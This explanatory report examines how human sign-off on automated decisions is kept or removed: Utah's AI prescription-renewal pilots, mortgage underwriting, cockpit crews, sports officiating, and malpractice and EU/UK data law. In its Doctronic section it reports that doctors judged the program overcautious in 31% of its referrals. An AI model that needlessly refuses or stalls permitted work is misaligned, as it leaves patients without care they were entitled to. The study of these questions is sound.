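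The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. All the parties signed it, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | What a doctor reviews | How long the phase lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | The first 250 patients |
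| Two | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The next 1,000 patients |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | The rest of the pilot |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the condition for leaving phase one from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. Leaving phase one still requires the office's approval. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can move on. Under the earlier condition, blood thinners could have advanced based on results for allergy pills.

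Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement requires them to check every case, and the state's list of contract changes doesn't include a reduction. The 10% figure probably belongs to phase three.

The agreement also changes what a doctor's name on a prescription means. Every renewal will carry a doctor's name, even in the later phases, when the doctor's only approval may be having set the program's protocol. A patient in phase three could therefore get a medicine under the name of a doctor who never saw the request. The state has promised not to discipline doctors for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI. In phase one, the contract still requires a doctor's approval, even though Utah has waived the legal requirement for it.

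### From 99.2% to 91%

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises 99.2% agreement with board-certified physicians on treatment plans, a much higher figure than the pilot has produced. That number comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not prescription renewals, and the company's founders were among its authors. In the same visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81% of the time. Treatment plans can match even when the diagnoses differ, because different illnesses often call for the same treatment.

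The state published results from the first five months of the pilot in May 2026. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the program referred the patient to a doctor for clinical reasons instead of renewing, the doctor agreed 69% of the time and considered the program overcautious the other 31%.

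If all the refusals were clinical, 1,000 requests would work out roughly as follows:

- The program recommends 720 renewals. The first doctor accepts about 655 and questions about 65.
- A second doctor accepts about 43 of those 65, so about 22 renewals have no doctor's support.
- The program refers 280 requests to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

On those assumptions, the program and the first doctor agree on about 85% of all requests. The 97% figure is biased in the program's favor, because a second doctor checked only the recommendations that the first had questioned. If second doctors had also checked the accepted ones, they would probably have questioned some of them.

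However, doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, 91% may be about as high as any single reviewer would score. The sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic, so the independent evaluation the state has started is important.

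The two kinds of disagreement also have different consequences. An unnecessary referral takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient, while an unsafe renewal could cause bleeding or a fall. The state's data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. It also said there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

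Phase one is too small to rule out rare harms. A program that made one dangerous error in every 500 renewals would have about a 61% chance of completing 250 without any. More importantly, measuring agreement with doctors can't show that a program is better than they are, because every disagreement counts against it. The test of IDx-DR was more informative because the Wisconsin center determined who was ill without relying on the doctors whose work the program would take over.

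### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the pilot was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

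The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, and that the program therefore already met the standard of care. That was a reasonable answer about phase one, but the board was objecting mainly to what came next. Officials also reminded board members that their role was advisory and that they should have acted in a public meeting.

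The board has more influence now than at the launch. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and new proposals go to that group before approval. The American College of Physicians has asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

How much safety patients would lose depends on how carefully doctors renew prescriptions now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, paying limited attention to each patient's recent tests. It also notes that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. If doctors often review renewals in name only, replacing that review with a program that asks every patient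 about side effects might be an improvement. But neither the memo nor the board gave precise national data on how thorough ordinary renewals are. Data on how often doctors outside the pilot refuse or change a renewal, and how often they are right to do so, would help.

The memo concedes the critics' strongest medical point, that missing records matter most in chronic disease, the area the pilot covers. But it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor. It proposes more safeguards for some riskier drugs. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

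Doctors could also lose a chance to see their patients. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other health problems. Even if a program made every renewal correctly, some of those problems could go undiscovered.

Liability caused a separate dispute. Doctronic's terms of service denied responsibility for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memo called for removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. The state now requires companies in these pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

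### More companies, and first prescriptions

Utah expanded the program before Doctronic had left phase one. A second company, Legion Health, can renew certain psychiatric medicines under stricter terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with Legion's program more than 98% of the time over its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure. Its early results of 91% and 97% would both have fallen below Legion's thresholds.

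By October 2026 the state had approved three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Two had not yet begun: August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans. The third, Nolla Health, launched in September and goes further than Doctronic because its program can issue a first prescription. It treats adults with mild or moderate acne using creams and other topical products. A doctor approves each prescription before it is issued for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The state describes the same order of stages, but with two doctors approving each early prescription and a monthly sample of at least 10% at the end.

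It is unclear whether these programs also need federal approval. Utah can waive only its own laws, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's program may count as a medical device under federal law. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, it was still in phase one, with doctors reviewing renewals before they were dispensed. The agreement ran only until October 2026, and the AI office would decide whether to extend it. Doctronic's website tells patients that a doctor doesn't need to approve each renewal, but that applies only to the later phases. Utah has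 shown that a state will let a company drop the doctor's approval, but not yet that a program can perform well enough to qualify.

### What made removal possible

Where experts are scarce, a machine can improve results without being as good as an expert. Bystanders have no cardiologist with them, and many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. Utah makes the same argument for its refill program, citing a shortage of primary care doctors. The argument is weaker there because some patients who use the program could have got a refill from their own doctor, and for them the program has to be at least as safe as that doctor.

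The machines' tasks are also narrow, and most can act alone only when little is at stake. AutoPap, ChestLink and laboratory computers release results that look normal, and Doctronic's program continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. Kentucky's automatic release from jail is similar, since the score can free a defendant but can't keep anyone locked up. The main exception is AEDs, which act on people who will almost certainly die without help. Nolla's program is another exception, which may explain why Utah limited it to acne creams.

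Sending difficult cases back to a person makes removing the sign-off safer but reduces the savings. Doctronic's program refers more than a quarter of requests, and ChestLink passed on more than nine-tenths of the X-rays. A referral also helps only if the patient is then seen. About a third of the young people whom the AI eye test flagged never saw a specialist, and a more accurate test wouldn't have helped them.

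Someone also has to answer for the machine's mistakes. Digital Diagnostics accepted that responsibility, laboratory directors already had it, and Congress protected bystanders who use AEDs from liability. Utah had to press Doctronic about responsibility months after the launch. The American Medical Association and some legislators want clearer rules on when AI can hold clinical authority, but malpractice insurance is probably more useful to a clinic deciding today whether to rely on a program.

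Accuracy mattered in all of these cases, and the FDA would not have authorized IDx-DR or AutoPap without trials. But IDx-DR had few users five years after passing its trial, and Doctronic got its waiver with no published trial of its program on renewals. Utah would learn much more from a randomized trial than from another thousand cases in which the program agreed with reviewers. The trial would assign patients to the program or to their usual way of getting refills, then count side effects and missed doses.

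## What happened to the human check in lending, the cockpit and sport?

Mortgage lenders, airlines and sports leagues have also had to decide how far to trust machines, but they find out about mistakes in different ways. A lender sees missed payments over several years, an airline has very few crashes to learn from, and television can show a bad line call within seconds. Different groups also have the power to keep or drop the human check, including pilots' unions, baseball players and the companies that buy mortgages.

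### Mortgages that no underwriter reads

An underwriter is the employee who decides whether a loan is safe enough to make. In the early 1990s, American underwriters applied limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value and on monthly payments relative to income. They used their own judgment in marginal cases, such as when a borrower had high payments but an excellent credit history. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that because defaults are so rare, an individual underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how to weigh these factors.

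Some lenders first programmed computers to copy their underwriters. These systems were fast and consistent, but they copied bad judgment as well as good. Statistical models built from past loans were more accurate, especially when they included credit scores, which summarize how people have handled earlier debts. Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. In 1995 a person still reviewed each application, but Freddie Mac told lenders to base the depth of the review on the score: basic above 660, fuller between 620 and 660, and particularly detailed below 620.

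Freddie Mac also had a one-page worksheet for adding up a loan's risk points, and a loan with 15 or fewer passed. Suppose two borrowers each put down 10%. The first has debt payments above half of their income, which adds 30 points, but a credit score over 790 takes off 16, so the loan passes with 14. The second has debt payments below a third of their income, which adds nothing, but a credit score of 640 adds 17, so the loan fails. An underwriter who applied the usual income limits would probably have preferred the second borrower.

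To compare the worksheet with human judgment, Freddie Mac used about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender. Scoring 700 of them took a few hours, while underwriters spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method approved about half the loans, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, foreclosures were almost three times as common among the loans the worksheet rejected as among those it accepted. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they accepted. Freddie Mac already owned the loans, so it could see what happened to those that either method would have turned down. This avoided much of the selective labels problem, though the sample left out applicants whom the original lender had refused.

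Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) used the same loans to test Loan Prospector, the underwriting program that Freddie Mac released in 1995. The table gives their results as reported by Foote and colleagues. Borrowers count as delinquent if they fell at least 90 days behind, and a delinquency rate of 1 is the average for the whole sample.

| Who or what chose the loans | Share accepted | Relative delinquency rate of accepted loans |
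|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | About 87% | 0.70 |

The 2000 version of Freddie Mac's underwriting program accepted far more loans than the human underwriters did, and a smaller proportion of them went bad. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) separates out the loans on which the program and the underwriters disagreed, which matter most for deciding whether underwriters should have a veto. Loans that only the 1995 program accepted had a relative delinquency rate of 0.21, compared with 1.75 for loans that only the underwriters accepted. Letting the underwriters overrule the program would have made the results much worse. However, Freddie Mac's own researchers did this analysis, the loans came from one affordable-housing program, and the payment records ended in 2001, well before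 the housing crash.

### Why lenders didn't wait for the results

Lenders began trying Loan Prospector in 1994, years before anyone could know how the loans in the comparison would turn out. Freddie Mac had evidence that its models predicted defaults, but not that they did so better than underwriters. Fannie Mae, the other big buyer of mortgages, released a competing program, Desktop Underwriter. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing rules. Lenders who adopted those versions can't have been responding to proof of better predictions.

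Lenders had more immediate reasons to adopt automated underwriting. During a refinancing boom in 1992 and 1993, they couldn't keep up with applications, and loans took an average of two months to close. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) describes a Fannie Mae study in which lenders who used automated underwriting from the start of an application saved about $1,300 per loan. The gain in speed was smaller than the advertising implied. A program could assess an application in minutes, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that adoption cut the average time from application to closing by only about four days, since many other steps remained.

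Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae also set the conditions for buying a loan. When Loan Prospector rated a loan "accept," Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis, so a lender who still had an underwriter assess the risk was paying for work the buyer didn't require. If the rating was "caution," a person had to review the loan before Freddie Mac would consider it. By 2002, about two-thirds of US home mortgages went through automated systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

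This is narrowing, and it went further each time Freddie Mac updated the program. Gates and colleagues ran 2002 applications through different versions of it. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of those from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83%. About three in ten of these applications no longer needed an underwriter's judgment, although the rule about which ratings required a review had not changed.

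Sending the hard cases to people may give them the cases they judge worst. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment with car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the human underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. A referral could still help if the underwriter obtains documents that the program hasn't seen. It can also serve a purpose other than accuracy, as in the EU, where applicants have a right to human intervention in some automated credit decisions.

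Automation changed lending standards as well as the way lenders applied them. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that lenders who adopted Loan Prospector made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income than lenders who adopted Desktop Underwriter. House prices rose faster where Loan Prospector's early adopters had a larger share of the market. Prices in different places also moved together more when their lenders relied on the same program. A flaw in a shared program can affect much of the market, while an underwriter with poor judgment affects only one lender's loans, and a comparison based on 1,000 loans would not detect that wider risk.

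### From three people in the cockpit to two

Flight engineers sat behind the two pilots and monitored the engines, fuel and other systems. The argument for keeping them was similar to the one for human sign-off, since a third person might catch something that the pilots and the equipment had missed. Their job was not strictly a sign-off, because they didn't approve a computer's decisions.

From 1948, US rules required a flight engineer on transport aircraft over 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but pilots' unions persuaded some airlines and arbitrators to keep a third person in the cockpit. United Airlines flew the 737 with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became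 a three-crew airliner*.

The dispute reached a crisis in 1980, when the FAA approved a larger DC-9 for two pilots. *For the record (4)*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision after an agreement with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) that averted a walkout. The task force examined 230 accidents on US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. The table shows the rates from *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). A crew-related accident is one in which investigators named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

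| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure, but three-person crews had fewer per hour. The two measures differ because, judging by the figures, flights with three-person crews lasted nearly twice as long on average. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Boeing claimed that two-person crews were safer and ALPA claimed the opposite, but McLucas and colleagues found neither claim convincing.

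They also looked at near-collisions that three-person crews had reported and noticed in time to take evasive action. The third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of them, which is about what one would expect if all three people were equally good at spotting other aircraft. This figure doesn't show how often the two pilots would have seen the aircraft too late without the third person.

The task force concluded that two people could operate the new jets safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. Here the evidence did come before the decision, because two-person jets had already made more than 19 million departures. It showed that two people were about as safe as three, not safer, but that was enough for airlines, which would no longer have to pay the third person. Manufacturers were also replacing the dials that engineers had watched with computerized displays and automatic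 systems. The job disappeared gradually as airlines retired older aircraft. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now describes the two-person crew as a change that followed rigorous testing.

### Why two pilots remain

Autopilots fly most of a long route, so aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and the change would let airlines carry fewer. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said any new arrangement would have to be at least as safe, and commissioned a study. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated."

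Much of the problem is that a lone pilot may fall ill or make a mistake. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors can't yet detect incapacitation as reliably as another pilot can, especially when the pilot is confused rather than unconscious. In the new study's simulator tests, a pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing an alternative airport, and nobody corrected it until the resting pilot returned.

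Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a two-person crew, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found that hard to follow, and some thought it unrealistic in an emergency. A more basic difficulty was that the pilot left flying had to wait up to 150 minutes for the other to return, and a better autopilot wouldn't shorten that wait. Healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

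These results don't prove that the arrangement is dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the planned systems, so the study couldn't assess whether those systems would solve the problems. One simulator experiment found that crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short, although few crews took part. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* mentions systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

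Pilots' unions oppose the idea. ALPA set out its case in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), and the European Cockpit Association warns that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Pilots have jobs to protect, but their own lives are also at risk in a crash, and the EASA-commissioned study supports their main objections. Some critics add that pilots who rely on automation get less practice at flying by hand.

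The unions' position is also easier to defend than it was in 1981. Two-person jets had been flying for about 15 years by then, so the task force could compare accident records. No comparable record exists for large passenger jets with one pilot at the controls for hours at a time. To rule out a rate of one crash per million flights with 95% confidence, airlines would need about three million flights without a crash. A regulator would have to allow those flights first, and is unlikely to do so without strong evidence from elsewhere.

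### Wimbledon's line judges

Tennis tournaments had years of data on line judges' accuracy before replacing them. From 2007, players at Wimbledon could challenge a line judge's call using Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to estimate where the ball landed. The psychologist George Mather (2008) analyzed 1,473 challenges from professional tournaments and found that players were right just under 40% of the time. Players challenged only calls they doubted, so that figure overstates how often the judges were wrong overall. Whitney and colleagues (2008) reviewed more than 4,000 randomly chosen points from Wimbledon and found 83 wrong calls, or about 2%.

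Hawk-Eye is more precise than line judges on close calls in tennis. Mather estimated that a line judge's uncertainty about where a ball had bounced was a little under 40 millimeters, while Hawk-Eye's makers reported an average error of 3.6 millimeters. Wimbledon still kept its line judges for another 17 years or so, and used Hawk-Eye only when a player asked for it.

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced all of its line judges, about 300 people, with electronic calls. The organizers said they wanted maximum accuracy and had found the technology robust in tests the year before. The change was also easier because other tournaments had moved first. The US Open and Australian Open had already switched, partly to reduce the number of people on court during the pandemic, and the men's tour had decided to use electronic calls throughout from 2025. The French Open kept its line judges that year. It is played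 on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that an umpire can inspect.

Wimbledon still has a chair umpire, and about 80 former line judges stayed on as match assistants. On 6 July 2025, an operator accidentally switched off part of the line-calling system on Centre Court for most of a game. The system missed three calls, including an out call against Sonay Kartal that would have given Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova the game. The umpire had the point replayed, and Kartal went on to win the game. The organizers apologized and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the ball tracking during a match, but they did not bring back the line judges. This suggests that one embarrassing failure is not enough to restore a human check once an institution has removed it.

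### Baseball's limited challenges

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate decides whether a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at passed through the strike zone. Umpires get about 94% of these calls right, according to UmpScorecards, a website that compares the calls with tracking data. Major League Baseball spent years testing two systems in the minor leagues, one in which a machine called every pitch and one in which it was used only when a player challenged the umpire's call. It chose the challenge system for 2026.

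Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, immediately and without help from the bench. In a trial in spring training in 2025, teams made an average of 4.1 challenges per game, and 52.2% overturned the umpire's call. Each challenge took about 14 seconds. If umpires judge 150 pitches in a game and get 6% wrong, they make nine mistakes, and challenges would correct about two of them.

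Having a machine call every pitch would presumably correct more mistakes than letting players challenge calls, but Commissioner Rob Manfred said the players' strong preference for challenges was a key factor in the league's choice. Some catchers have built careers on framing, the skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, which would be worthless if a machine made every call. The league would have had a harder time introducing a system that most players disliked, although the players couldn't have forced the decision because team owners held six of the 11 seats on the committee that approved it. Tennis line judges, who worked at tournaments for short periods, had much less influence.

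A correct call is also harder to define in baseball than in tennis. A tennis line is painted on the court, but the top and bottom of the strike zone depend on the batter, and umpires have traditionally called a rounder zone than the one in the rulebook. Before the league could use the machine, it had to define the zone as a flat rectangle from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Applying that definition to every pitch would have removed mistakes, but it would also have changed how people pitch and hit.

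Baseball has reversed the usual sign-off arrangement. The umpire decides first, and the machine reviews the decision only if a player objects. Players get so few challenges that they have a reason to save them for pitches that could decide a game. The system therefore probably corrects a larger share of the mistakes on those pitches than of mistakes overall.

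## How do law and liability keep a human in place or push one out?

Baseball players had enough influence to limit what the machine could do. Patients, borrowers and job applicants rarely do, so whether a person reviews their case depends largely on the law. Negligence law can expose a doctor to liability for ignoring a better machine, while some statutes require a human decision no matter how accurate the machine is.

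### How malpractice law could push doctors out

Doctors commit malpractice when they harm a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would give. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once a program diagnoses better than doctors, this rule will push doctors out in four steps:

1. The program becomes the standard of care. A hospital that relies on doctors alone is using a method it knows to be less accurate, and a patient whose tumor they miss can sue on that basis. Cost is unlikely to be a good defense. An MRI scanner can cost $3 million, but so many patients share the cost that failing to use one is often malpractice.
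2. Overrides become risky. A doctor who wrongly rejects the program's diagnosis has departed from the standard. One who wrongly accepts it has followed the standard, so the patient will find negligence harder to prove. Malpractice insurers will discourage overrides.
3. Demand for specialists falls. A program that only assists a doctor is an extra expense, so hospitals save money by having technicians collect the data and employing fewer specialists. Fewer young doctors then train in the field.
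4. Independent data dry up. Programs learn mostly from doctors' judgments. If new records contain mainly the program's own diagnoses, and treatments based on them, a consistent mistake may leave no trace in the data.

The first step has a precedent in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington State's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. But few courts have followed that decision, and some states still let doctors defend themselves by showing they did what their colleagues do. Froomkin and colleagues expect the pressure to build more slowly in those states, until most specialists use the program.

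To stop the later steps, they would define the standard of care as using the program plus meaningful review by a doctor. They also considered protecting doctors who overrule the program, except in cases of gross negligence, but feared this would encourage too many overrides. They admit that their own proposal would be expensive, could put care out of some patients' reach and might not be a permanent solution.

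The proposal also becomes harder to justify as the program improves. Suppose a program reads 100,000 scans and gets 5% wrong, and reviewers correct a fifth of its errors but also overrule 2% of its correct readings. They make 1,000 corrections that could help train a better program, and spoil 1,900 correct readings. If the program's error rate falls to 0.5% and the reviewers correct and overrule at the same rates, they make only 100 useful corrections and spoil 1,990 correct readings. About 20 patients then lose a correct diagnosis for each useful correction, up from about two.

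Doctors could provide independent data without approving every case. They could read a random sample of scans without seeing the program's answers, which would expose its consistent mistakes at a fraction of the cost. Froomkin and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a tax-funded corps of expert radiologists to monitor the programs, but think its size would be hard to decide. Breast screening programs also learn about many missed cancers when women later develop symptoms. The argument for having doctors review every case is therefore strongest where the true diagnosis is seldom discovered.

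### Would a court make doctors follow the machine?

English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, a test from *Bolam* (1957). Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also stand up to logical scrutiny, so doctors can't defend an outdated method just by finding colleagues who still use it.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under these tests a program's greater accuracy doesn't by itself oblige doctors to use it. They would have that duty only if regulators had approved the program, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and its makers had disclosed enough about its data and limits. Doctors would have to follow a particular recommendation only if they could also understand, in clinical terms, why the program made it.

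Where all of those conditions hold, Berz's position is close to Froomkin and colleagues' first step. Courts would expect doctors to use the program, and a doctor who didn't would need a better reason than general unease, for example that the patient was unlike those the program was designed for. Berz's conditions would delay the duty to use the program and give NICE much of the power to decide when that duty begins.

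One of Berz's reasons is that a good average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a program is right for 90% of patients and doctors are right for 85%, but for the one patient in ten with an unusual condition, the program is right only 60% of the time and doctors 80%. A blanket duty to follow the program would hurt those patients. The objection is sound, but it also means that nobody has demonstrated the machine's superiority for that group. Froomkin and colleagues would likewise warn doctors not to rely on a program for groups that people still diagnose better, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

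Berz's demand for an explanation is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. Berz replies that AI programs don't yet face the same standards of testing as drugs, but that is an argument for better trials. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference to their performance.

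Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. Mello and Guha (2024) searched American court decisions and found only 51 cases in which people blamed software of any kind for a physical injury. Most of the evidence on how juries might react therefore comes from experiments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

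Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested the situation that worries Froomkin and colleagues most. Participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%, too close to 56% to rule out chance. A second story, about a missed cancer, produced the same pattern. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed the effect of disagreeing with it in the brain-bleed story but made no clear difference in the cancer story.

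These are reactions to short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury's deliberation. Still, they suggest that radiologists have good reason to fear rejecting an AI's warning. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings. If they had been more afraid of lawsuits, they might have recalled many more healthy women. Liability could therefore discourage overrides even when they are useful.

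This gives the doctor a reason to agree with the program but gives the hospital no immediate reason to remove the doctor, so the likelier first result is nominal review. The program's maker may also prefer to keep a doctor in place because, as Froomkin and colleagues note, an injured patient's claim could otherwise become one about a defective product. A new EU directive strengthens such claims by letting courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

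### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let people give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In those cases, people can request a human review after the decision, but Article 22 doesn't require a human to sign off beforehand.

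The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. Regulators' guidance narrowed this loophole by requiring the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, called the weights a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise,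 the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

The ruling means a better score can attract more regulation. Lenders rely more on a score they trust, so evidence that it outperforms loan officers makes it more likely to count as a decision. A mediocre score that staff often disregard might fall outside Article 22. The court did not specify how much reliance makes a score a decision.

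The rule may also loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many that assess borrowers or job applicants, to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

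Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. For most of these systems, someone must be able to step in, which is closer to monitoring than to sign-off. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

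A company might argue that its system isn't high-risk because an employee makes the final decision. In its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, open for comment until 23 June 2026, the Commission rejects that argument if the employee can't actually overturn the output. Like the court in the SCHUFA case, the Commission considers what the person can do in practice, not just their formal role.

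A reviewer who has the power to overturn an output may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Bauer points out that regulators can check whether a company has assigned and trained a reviewer, but can't easily see whether that person would catch a mistake. Bauer cites a randomized study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A company could meet every requirement an inspector can observe and still have reviewers who make such errors.

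The EU has also postponed these duties. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in certain regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. Article 22 remains in force.

### Britain relaxes its rule

The UK kept Article 22's general ban on fully automated significant decisions when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organizations make most such decisions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, so organizations can't avoid the safeguards with a token approval.

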